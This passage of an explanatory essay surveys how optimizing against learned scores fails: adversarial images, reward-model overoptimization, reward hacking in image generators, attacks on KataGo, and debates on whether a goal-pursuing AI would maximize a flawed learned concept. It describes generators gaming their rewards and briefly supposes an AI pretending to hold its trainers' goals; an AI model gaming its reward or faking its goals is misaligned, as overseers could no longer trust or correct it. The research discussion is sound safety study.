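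The formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited training data of perfect quality. They also predict that matching people would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. This figure is unreliable because it extrapolates by a factor of about a billion from the largest network trained, and a better training method could change the curve. Still, the estimate makes it unlikely that scaling up the present method alone will close the gap.

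Progress since then seems to have been slow. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the usual leaderboard for such results. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the same leaderboard all date from 2018 to 2024. The leaderboard may omit newer work, but nobody appears to have confirmed a higher figure from 2025 or 2026.

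*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), which proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training, shows why confirmation matters. The network receives several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and shifts, and makes a separate prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions and prevents a class from winning just because one layer gives it a very high score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, and about 78% and 51% when they added light adversarial training. When they optimized images against the network, the changes resembled the target class. They took this as a sign of robustness because they hypothesized that a model whose adversarial examples look meaningful to people will also resist attacks.

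Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its published code and attacked it again. They found that its randomness and the CrossMax rule made the loss so uneven that gradients no longer led to the perturbations that fool it. So they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, made the perturbations against that version, and averaged each gradient over many random copies. The perturbations also fooled the original. Robust accuracy fell with each improvement to the attack:

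| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 gradient steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made against the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further standard refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from 100 test images and the published version without adversarial training. The larger networks behind the highest claims were never released, so nobody has checked those claims. Still, the result refutes the hypothesis in its general form, because this network had very human-looking gradients but little robustness. Summing pictures at many resolutions, as Fort and Whitaker later did to draw scenes with CLIP, can make an optimized change look meaningful even if the classifier would also accept meaningless ones.

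### Whether people can tell what the machine saw

All these comparisons assume that people's own categories are free of such faults. In experiments that Zhou and Firestone published in 2019, and that Buckner discusses, people often guessed a computer's label for an adversarial image. Some of the images were fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues.

In 2020 Dujmović and colleagues replied that the agreement was weak, varied greatly from image to image, and depended on the choices offered. Suppose a fooling image of yellow and black stripes gets the label "school bus". A person choosing between "school bus" and "strawberry" needs only the colour. If the choice is between "school bus" and "taxi", the colour no longer helps, and the picture contains no bus to identify. People's guesses therefore fit the view of Nguyen and colleagues that many fooling images contain part of the object.

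Changes to real photographs give a more direct test. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, in which perturbations made against ordinary networks misled people who had limited time to look. In 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues found a subtler effect in people who were not rushed. They showed two versions of one photograph, perturbed towards different classes, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than a couple of brightness steps.

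Human perception thus responds to the same changes that fool networks, but only slightly. A change that makes a network confidently label a vase as a cat gives people a faint preference in a forced choice, and no one who sees the picture alone would call it a cat.

### Changes that mislead both

Perturbations made against robust networks have a much stronger effect on people. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their research team label the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 test images that had fooled their best network. On average, the three got about 64% right, about 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the same images before the attack. GPT-4 got 44%.

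The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid because too few of the four raters could identify the original class. In 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a picture of something else. Assuming people would correctly label every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

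More than a quarter of the best network's "errors" are images that no longer fit their official label. The match between the two figures near 90% is less convincing, because one comes from a long extrapolation and the other from three raters looking at tiny images. The researchers also note that the attacks targeted the network, so the figure doesn't measure how people would do against attacks designed for them.

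Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, came closer to such an attack. They trained networks to resist changes with a total size of up to 1, 3 or 10, then used the networks to design changes of up to 30 that would turn one class into another. These changes strongly and predictably altered what people said the images showed after seeing them for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of size 30 and changes designed with ordinary networks had no effect.

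On this scale, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and the greatest possible difference between two images of 224 by 224 pixels is about 388. A change of 30 spread evenly over the image shifts each value by about 20 brightness steps. That is visible, and about twelve times as large as the change Szegedy and colleagues used to turn photographs into "ostriches". It is about the same total size as switching every value in a patch of 17 by 17 pixels from one extreme to the other. A change of 30 is enough for the search to draw the faint muzzle and eyes of a dog over much of a picture, and people who then report a dog are responding to features that are really in the image.

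The researchers call these places "wormholes" because a short distance in pixels connects images that people see as very different things. They don't know whether every image has a wormhole nearby, or whether wormholes can lead to any class. The smallest change the search found that altered a robust network's label often changed the human label too, so the network's category and the human one have similar boundaries near photographs. But robustness may not be sufficient for this similarity. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and 17 other robust classifiers, and disputes the general inference from robustness to human-like categories.

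### Neurons in monkeys

In monkeys, researchers can record single neurons and search for images that activate them, much as in feature visualization. Ponce and colleagues did this in 2019 in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. An image generator produced a set of pictures, a monkey looked at them, and an evolutionary algorithm kept and varied the pictures that made a chosen neuron fire most. Like the evolutionary searches of Nguyen and colleagues, this procedure needs only the responses to each picture. The pictures came to contain distorted, oddly combined shapes like parts of faces and bodies, and many activated the neurons more than any natural image the researchers tried.

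The same year, Bashivan and colleagues fitted an artificial network to recordings from monkeys' V4, an earlier visual area. They used the network's gradients to optimize images, then showed those images to the monkeys. Many of the recorded sites responded more strongly to them than to any of the natural images. The optimized images looked more like textures than objects.

Biological neurons also reach their highest measured activity on images that don't occur in nature. They can be sensitive to small changes as well. Guo and colleagues reported in 2022 that perturbations designed for individual neurons in monkeys changed the neurons' responses about as much as comparable perturbations change the responses of units in adversarially trained networks.

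These results don't show that a monkey would mistake such a picture for a face, because what an animal recognises depends on many neurons together. The generator that Ponce and colleagues used also kept their search away from static, so nobody knows whether static would have activated the neurons even more.

### A search that nobody can run on a person

Human categories very probably have unnatural extremes, at least in the sense that some made-up images will produce a stronger response than any natural one. That does not settle whether people would confidently recognise an animal in an image that otherwise looks like static. No experiment described here found such an image, but none could have searched for one as thoroughly as researchers search networks.

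One obstacle is the number of images. Gupta and colleagues ran up to 50,000 images per class through each network in their main comparison. Viewing 50,000 images at 0.8 seconds each would take a person about 11 hours without breaks, and they would get tired, bored and familiar with the material.

The other is that nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels, so researchers have to design the images on a network and hope that they transfer to people. This makes any target look more robust than it is. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 46% when the attacker used the network's gradients, but 64% when the attacker had to work without them. Gaziv and colleagues therefore describe their estimates of human sensitivity as lower bounds.

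Viewing time further complicates the comparison. A network's answer doesn't depend on how long the image is shown, but a person can look again. Several of the experiments used short exposures, which leave little time for a second look and probably make people respond more like networks. With unlimited time, people can notice that what looked like a dog's muzzle is only a pattern of smudges on a bird's wing. A network's answer counts as an error when it conflicts with people's considered judgment. People have no such outside standard, so their nearest equivalent of a fooling image is one that they label confidently at a glance and then reject when they look carefully.

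## What happens when a system is trained to maximize a learned score

Most of the searches described so far optimize one image at a time. Suppose the office supply firm instead trains an image generator to produce pictures that its paperclip network scores highly. After each batch, training adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring pictures more frequent. Over thousands of steps, the generator's whole output moves towards whatever the network scores highest, whether or not people would call it a paperclip. Developers train chatbots and image generators in much the same way, usually with a score meant to predict what people prefer.

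### Reward models and the penalty for drifting

A network that supplies such a score is called a reward model. To build one for a chatbot, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a network $r$ to give each answer a single number, so that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

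An answer that scores two points more than another should win about 88% of comparisons between them. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, as with logits. The comparisons cover the kinds of answers a language model ordinarily writes and only loosely constrain the scores of other texts.

The developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot produces answers and the training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$, so the trained model $\pi$ maximizes

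$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The penalty is large if the trained model often gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. The ideal solution is the tilted distribution from classifier guidance, with strength $1/\lambda$. In the paperclip generator example, lowering $\lambda$ from 1.25 to 0.83 would therefore change the output from mostly paperclips to mostly unnatural patterns.

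### Wrong measurements and wrong objectives

Training on a score can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to breadth. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues rewarded an image generator for the size of its compressed image files, and it learned to produce noise. The measurement was accurate, since noise does make large files. A better network could not have helped, because the objective was a poor description of what people want from a picture.

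In a failure of breadth, by contrast, the score is high for something that lacks the property it is supposed to measure. A perfectly accurate measure of that property would prevent this kind of failure but not the other, which is one way to tell them apart. Real cases often involve both.

Black and colleagues also found a case that is mostly about breadth. They had LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describe each generated picture, and rewarded the generator when the description closely matched the prompt. Some prompts asked for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles with the words "sixx ttutttas" above them. An accurate count would have given this picture a low score, but written words can mislead LLaVA, much as a note with "iPod" written on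 it can mislead CLIP when it is stuck to an apple.

Like the evolutionary searches for fooling images, the training used only the score of each finished picture, not the score's gradient. It produced lettering rather than static, perhaps because reinforcement learning can only reinforce pictures the generator already makes occasionally, and a generator trained on pictures from the web sometimes produces words.

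### A gold score that rises and then falls

It is expensive to measure how far a score diverges from the human preferences it stands for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and checked how the gold score changed.

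The gold score is the goal by definition, so the design rules out a badly chosen objective. If the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, the proxy must be giving high scores to the wrong answers.

They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ selection leaves the language model unchanged, draws $n$ answers from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This moves the output away from the starting model by a KL divergence of

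$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000. The other way was reinforcement learning, mostly without a drift penalty. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, and the average gold score of the starting model set to zero, these curves fitted well:

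$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the improvement reverses. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gold score would peak when choosing from about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more would lower it. If $\beta$ were 0.1 instead, the peak would be twice as high, but reaching it would take about 200 billion answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance.

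The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold right at the start, where its slope is infinite.

### Noise alone would not make it fall

Picking the highest scores always favours lucky errors, so some disappointment is inevitable. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both with a normal distribution and a mean of zero. Then the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

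$$\hat{x}\;\frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, answers with a proxy score of 4 have an average gold score of 2, and answers with a proxy score of 8 have an average gold score of 4. The average gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls. Since the measured gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that something else was involved or that the noise was less well-behaved than assumed. They think the main cause was that optimization moved the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the optimized model will then write answers that are far too long.

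This is the same kind of fault as in the fooling images, but it develops gradually. Answers improved as the proxy score rose, up to a point, and then got worse. So a score based on a broad learned category can still be a useful target if the optimization stops in time.

### Larger proxies, more data and weaker penalties

Larger proxies had a lower $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons performed equally well under optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If that is right, ordinary test results predict how a score will behave when optimized better than the experiments on fooling images suggest. The size of the language model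 made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The drift penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also caution against comparing methods by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning required a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ selection for the same improvement.

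The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold model is also a learned network, whose concepts have their own breadth. When optimization found answers that the gold model scored too highly, the experiment counted them as good. The curves therefore show how one network's scores diverge from another's, and a proxy trained on real people's choices may diverge from their wishes sooner.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the idea with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a formula from information theory that includes the amount of preference data as well as the KL divergence. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results and held for both best-of-$n$ selection and tilting. This study, too, uses a network as the standard.

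### Image generators that learn to please a score

In image generators, the effects of maximizing a learned score are visible. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same generator, Janus-Pro, separately on several rewards. "Reward hacking" means raising a reward without achieving what it stands for. Maximizing HPS, a version of CLIP trained to predict which image people prefer, made the pictures oversaturated, with vibrant backgrounds. Maximizing the score from Grounding DINO, an object detector, or ORM, a language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt, made the scenes simple and centred on the objects.

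All the rewards also led to malformed pictures, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such a defect, and scored both with each model. People also use the models ImageReward, Aesthetic Score and UnifiedReward as rewards.

| Reward model | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
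|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |

HPS did little better than chance. It is meant to predict people's preferences, and people presumably prefer rackets that aren't bent, so this is a failure of breadth. Grounding DINO's many ties are harder to classify. A detector that reports a racket when the racket is bent is arguably working as intended, and the problem is more that object detection was used as the whole objective.

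Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together reduced the problem only partly, since neither penalizes such defects reliably. Hong and colleagues then used an existing multimodal model to judge whether an image contained defects, after tuning its instructions on about 200 example images. This new score was higher for the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to the HPS reward raised a benchmark's realism rating from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its beauty rating from 0.61 to 0.55. The untrained generator had a realism rating of only 0.36, so even training on HPS alone had made the pictures more realistic on average, despite the defects. The added score is also learned, so a longer search might well find defects that it misses.

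### What the drift penalty prevents and what it costs

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports figures for a generator trained with Flow-GRPO on PickScore, another model of human preferences, with and without a drift penalty. The last two columns contain scores not used in training.

| Generator | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
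| Before training | 22.34 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| Trained without penalty | 23.41 | 1.24 | 6.15 |
| Trained with penalty | 23.31 | 1.28 | 5.92 |

The penalty reduced the gain in PickScore by about a tenth. ImageReward was slightly higher with the penalty, which may mean that the last part of the PickScore gain was not a real improvement, but the aesthetic score was lower. These differences in learned scores are too small to show whether the pictures were better. In another experiment, a penalty that adapts during training kept the reward high and produced fewer pictures with blank white backgrounds, a fault people can see for themselves.

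*GARDO* (2025) describes a more obvious failure. When the reward measured only how well a program could read the text in a picture, the generator produced readable text at the expense of the rest of the image. By the test above, this is mainly a badly chosen objective, because the text was readable. A drift penalty still helps, because it keeps the generator close to ordinary pictures even in respects the reward doesn't measure. But *GARDO* also explains that, because the starting model is imperfect, penalizing departures from it slows learning and discourages the generator from exploring new kinds of picture that would deserve a high score. The paper's method therefore varies the penalty according to how uncertain the reward is.

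Another approach is to repair the score. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as a lack of robustness in the reward model. Its method takes gradients from a version of the reward that is less sensitive to small changes in the image or the model's weights, and the paper reports that this reduces reward hacking. Robust classifiers are based on similar reasoning, and they still accept a good deal of noise.

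### Every possible one-word answer

Gradient searches can miss the highest-scoring input, but when the texts are short enough, researchers can score every possible one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten openly available reward models, scoring every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, bits of computer code, emoji and control characters.

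For the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, the top answers were sensible. They included "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder", "HOPE" and "sonder", a recently coined word for realizing that strangers have lives as rich as one's own. None of the top answers resembled the static that fools image classifiers, although the candidates included many meaningless strings. "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "love" 4.34, which corresponds to a 55% preference for "LOVE" over "love".

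The bottom of the list included "murderers" and "Hitler", but also "pathologist", which scored −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31. Across the models, Christian and colleagues also found very low scores for words that refer to groups of people, including "Black people", "Jews" and "homosexuals". They suggest that this is an unintended result of training the models to avoid harmful text. Such words often occur in hateful passages that human raters marked down, so a model may learn to penalize the words themselves. The learned category of offensive answers would then be too broad, because it would include harmless mentions of these groups.

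The ten models also disagreed considerably, even when they came from the same developer, and they overvalued common tokens. A high score may therefore reflect the particular reward model as much as human preferences. This is some reason to expect that optimizing against different models would produce different faults.

The highest-scoring answer was good, but the exhaustive search covered only single-token answers. There are about 65 billion answers of two tokens and 17 quadrillion of three, so searching them all soon becomes impossible. For longer answers, the researchers had to go back to using gradients to suggest which token to replace next, and they found similar biases. The exhaustive search shows that a learned score can have a reasonable maximum when the options are few and mostly meaningful, but not how that maximum changes as the number of options grows.

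### Circular groups in Go

Errors by KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, are harder to blame on poor labels or limited ability than errors in the scores above, which all imitate judgments by people or by other models. KataGo plays far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, and its labels were the actual results of the games. Winning is exactly what its developers wanted. Its network estimates the probability of winning from any position, and the program looks ahead through many possible continuations to choose a move.

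In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. Its first successful strategy was to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this completely.

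The next opponent found a weakness that was harder to fix. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The opponent won 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move. Yet the opponent plays badly in general and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from its games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program over 90% of the time.

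KataGo's network thus counts a class of lost positions as winning, though amateurs can recognize them as lost. The objective was correct, so the fault is that the network's concept of a winning position is too broad. In the overoptimization experiments by Gao and colleagues, the system that maximized the score also found the errors in it. KataGo, by contrast, rarely met these positions in self-play, and an opponent had to lead it to them. Its search for high-scoring moves then kept it from escaping, because every continuation looked like a win.

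### How later defences fared

From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games started from positions with circular groups. The original opponent soon stopped winning against the new networks. But after further training, the opponent won 47% of its games against a network from May 2023, using a slightly different version of the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again and tried two more. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. They trained new attackers against every defended program. The table gives their results and those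 of Wang and colleagues. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the work.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, practice positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, practice positions | 65,536 | 27% |
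| KataGo, May 2024, practice positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against a new attacker, but the rows don't rank the defences fairly because the attackers differed in skill and training time. The attackers mostly found new kinds of ring, with a different size or arrangement of stones inside. People would consider these minor variations, but the defended networks had evidently learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. That attack won 91% of games at a lower level of search.

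The defences did make attacks harder. Training one new attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program with nine rounds of defence. The attacker won 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The researchers think that training against a much larger variety of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

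Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Using 24 recorded games by the original attacker, they estimate that the attacker's chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. They did not train a new attacker against their network, which would have been a harder test.

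The vision transformer's failure suggests that the type of network isn't the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore strategies that its network wrongly rates as weak. KataGo's developers released their first official version with transformer networks in July 2026 and planned to use them for further self-play. The new networks are stronger on average, but nobody appears to have published a test of them against an attacker trained to beat them.

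## What the evidence implies for an AI that pursues a learned concept

KataGo can only place stones on a board, so its mistaken idea of a winning position costs it nothing worse than a game. People who worry about future AI have in mind systems that make plans and carry them out in the world. Suppose the office supply firm buys such a system and sets it to produce as many paperclips as possible. The fear that its concept of a paperclip would fail in this role rests on three claims:

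1. The system's goal is a learned concept, such as an internal score for how much something counts as a paperclip.
2. The system searches for the states of the world that score highest and brings them about.
3. Those states lie outside what people would recognise as paperclips.

If all three are true, the warehouses fill up with whatever scores highest as a paperclip, which might be specks of wire with a certain double bend, or a pattern in metal that nobody has a name for. These things are paperclips only by the system's own concept, which scores them higher than any paperclip made before. If the concept is "happy person" or "good outcome" instead, the same steps lead to a future that the AI rates very highly and people would find worthless.

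The image experiments are evidence almost entirely about where the highest-scoring states lie. A classifier has no goal. Researchers ran the search, and they chose where it started, how much computation it could use and what changes it could make. The experiments with reward models come a little closer to the case of an AI pursuing a goal, because training changed a whole system to raise its score. But an outside procedure did the maximizing there too, and a chatbot that has learned to give high-scoring answers need not have the score as a goal. Fooling images are therefore no evidence that an AI will have a goal, or that it will search hard for ways to achieve it.

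### How accurate the concept has to be

Let $u(x)$ be the real value of a state $x$ and $\hat{u}(x)$ the learned score. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on any state the system can bring about. If $x^*$ is the best of these states and $\hat{x}$ is the one with the highest learned score, then

$$u(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; \hat{u}(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat{u}(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

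If the learned score is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, a system that pursues it loses at most $2\varepsilon$. For example, if values run from 0 to 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the loss is at most 1, which most people would accept.

The guarantee requires the error to stay within the limit on every reachable state, but a test set measures only the average error on natural states. Suppose one plan in a billion is scored 30 points too high. A system that considers 1,000 random plans has about a one in a million chance of finding an overscored one. A system that considers ten billion will almost certainly find one and choose it, and a search that follows the score upwards could find one much sooner.

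### Faces with noses

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. He warned that if an AI's values lacked just one part of it, such as boredom, the AI might repeat the same perfect moment forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that this only shows what happens when a component of value is missing entirely. It doesn't show much about small errors, which she expects from a system trained on a lot of data.

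Grace compared values with faces. A face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but image generators don't leave out noses. Almost none of the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits have anything obviously wrong with them, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person who tries to write down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Networks learn from examples instead, and Grace thinks they have already learned what faces look like better than people have.

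She also treats the distance $d$ between an AI's values and human values as something that only has to be small enough. People's values also differ from one another, so some distance must be tolerable, and more training data should make $d$ smaller. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its trainers want, since its real goals could be almost anything.

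This is good evidence against the idea that a network would forget part of a complicated concept. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* accepts this, and adds that language models follow the English order of adjectives without anyone programming it. But a network's largest error can be large even when its average error is small, and the guarantee above depends on the largest error.

Ege Erdil raised a similar objection in a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez about Grace's essay. He disliked describing a difference in values by one number, because two sets of values that differ in any material way will differ a lot in some possible world. Fernandez suggested defining the distance by comparing, by your own standards, the futures that would result if each set of values determined the whole future. Erdil said he would expect this distance to be very large even between himself and Fernandez. If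 he is right, either $d$ is not small for anyone, or people already live with a large $d$ because nobody gets to choose the whole future.

### The most facelike image

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to Grace's comparison, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Asked what he meant, he explained that Grace had shown that AIs can figure out what a face is, but that the most facelike thing possible by an AI's standards is not much like a human face.

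In the online discussion that followed, one commenter called the request confused. A face generator such as StyleGAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the most probable list is all zeros. The commenter gave that list to a version of StyleGAN and posted the result, a normal face. Someone could instead search for the image that scores highest with the discriminator, the network trained alongside the generator to tell real photographs from generated ones. The commenter didn't see why that would matter, since nobody uses such a model that way.

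The face generated from all zeros shows only that the generator works well at the centre of its input space. It can't show which image would score highest for "face", because it was made without using any such score. Each number in the input comes from a bell curve centred on zero, so the all-zero list has the highest probability density, but it is still an unusual input. A list of 512 such numbers is nearly always at a distance of between 20 and 25 from the all-zero list, because many small departures from zero add up.

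Another commenter answered that a system with a goal needs the highest-scoring output. To write an excellent essay, you need a reliable sense of what makes an essay good. Knowing which essay is most probable doesn't help, and the most probable text from a language model tends to be one word repeated over and over. On this view, a generator is evidence that networks can learn what typical faces are like, but not that they can learn a score that stays correct under strong optimization, which the commenter considers far more difficult.

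Some participants predicted that a search against the discriminator would produce something horrifying, but nobody posted the result of one. The experiments on other networks mostly support Soares. Without an image prior, searches against ordinary classifiers nearly always produced unrecognisable images. The clearest exception is the exhaustive search over one-word answers, where the reward model scored sensible answers highest, but that search covered few options.

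Grace and Soares may both be right. Grace claimed that learned models of faces don't leave out anything important, and the portraits support this. As another commenter pointed out, she never claimed that face classifiers can withstand attack.

### Sampling a plan instead of maximizing a score

The faces analogy also had a more ambitious defender, who proposed that future AIs might plan the way diffusion models draw. One network would learn which courses of events are realistic, another would learn which are good, and the system would sample plans from

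$$p(\text{plan} \mid \text{good}) \;\propto\; p(\text{plan})\; p(\text{good} \mid \text{plan})$$

This is classifier guidance at a strength of 1, applied to plans instead of pictures. A better generator makes the plans more realistic, and a better evaluator brings them closer to what people want, so neither improvement pushes the system towards a distorted extreme. The defender thought the dangerous failure would instead come from an evaluator too weak to tell good plans from bad ones, and would resemble a realistic picture of a corpse when someone had asked for a happy child.

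That would still be a failure of breadth, and harder to notice than an image of static. A mild example is the unconvincing corgis to which Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier assigned a probability of about 50%.

The commenter who had argued for the maximum objected that staying typical restricts a planner much more than it restricts a generator of faces. A plan to do something nobody has done is atypical by definition, so the planner must either stay close to familiar plans or use guidance strong enough to leave them. In the paperclip generator example, unnatural patterns take over when guidance is strong.

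The defender proposed to keep retraining the planner on its own simulated plans, so that new things become familiar, and to retrain the evaluator alongside it. That might work, but it depends on whoever supplies the evaluator's new labels. Another participant doubted that sampling could compete with the explicit search that Go programs use, which is much better at finding rare winning options. But explicit search is also better at finding errors in whatever it relies on.

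Grace questions whether most AI systems will maximize anything. A thermostat pursues a temperature in a sense, but it doesn't acquire resources to heat the room better. She thinks many useful systems could resemble a large set of learned reflexes. They would reliably bring about an outcome in familiar circumstances without looking for strange new ways to achieve it. If strong maximizers tend to do damage, buyers have a reason to prefer these reflex-like systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She admits that the market would probably still produce more goal-directed systems than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers.

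### Rare errors and plans that nobody can check

Fernandez put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 60% or 70% if people built AI as capable as humans, yet he found Grace's argument about values the best part of her essay. Erdil was less worried than Grace but found the same argument weak. Their conversation focused on two differences between drawing faces and acting in the world.

The harm an error does depends on what the system is used for. Erdil guessed that a million faces from a generator would include one or two that look very wrong. A bad face does no harm, and the developers can use it to improve the model. A system that makes 1,000 important decisions a day with the same error rate would make its first serious mistake after about three years on average. If a single mistake can be catastrophic, a low average error rate does not make the system safe. Erdil credited this distinction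 between low-stakes and high-stakes learning to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher.

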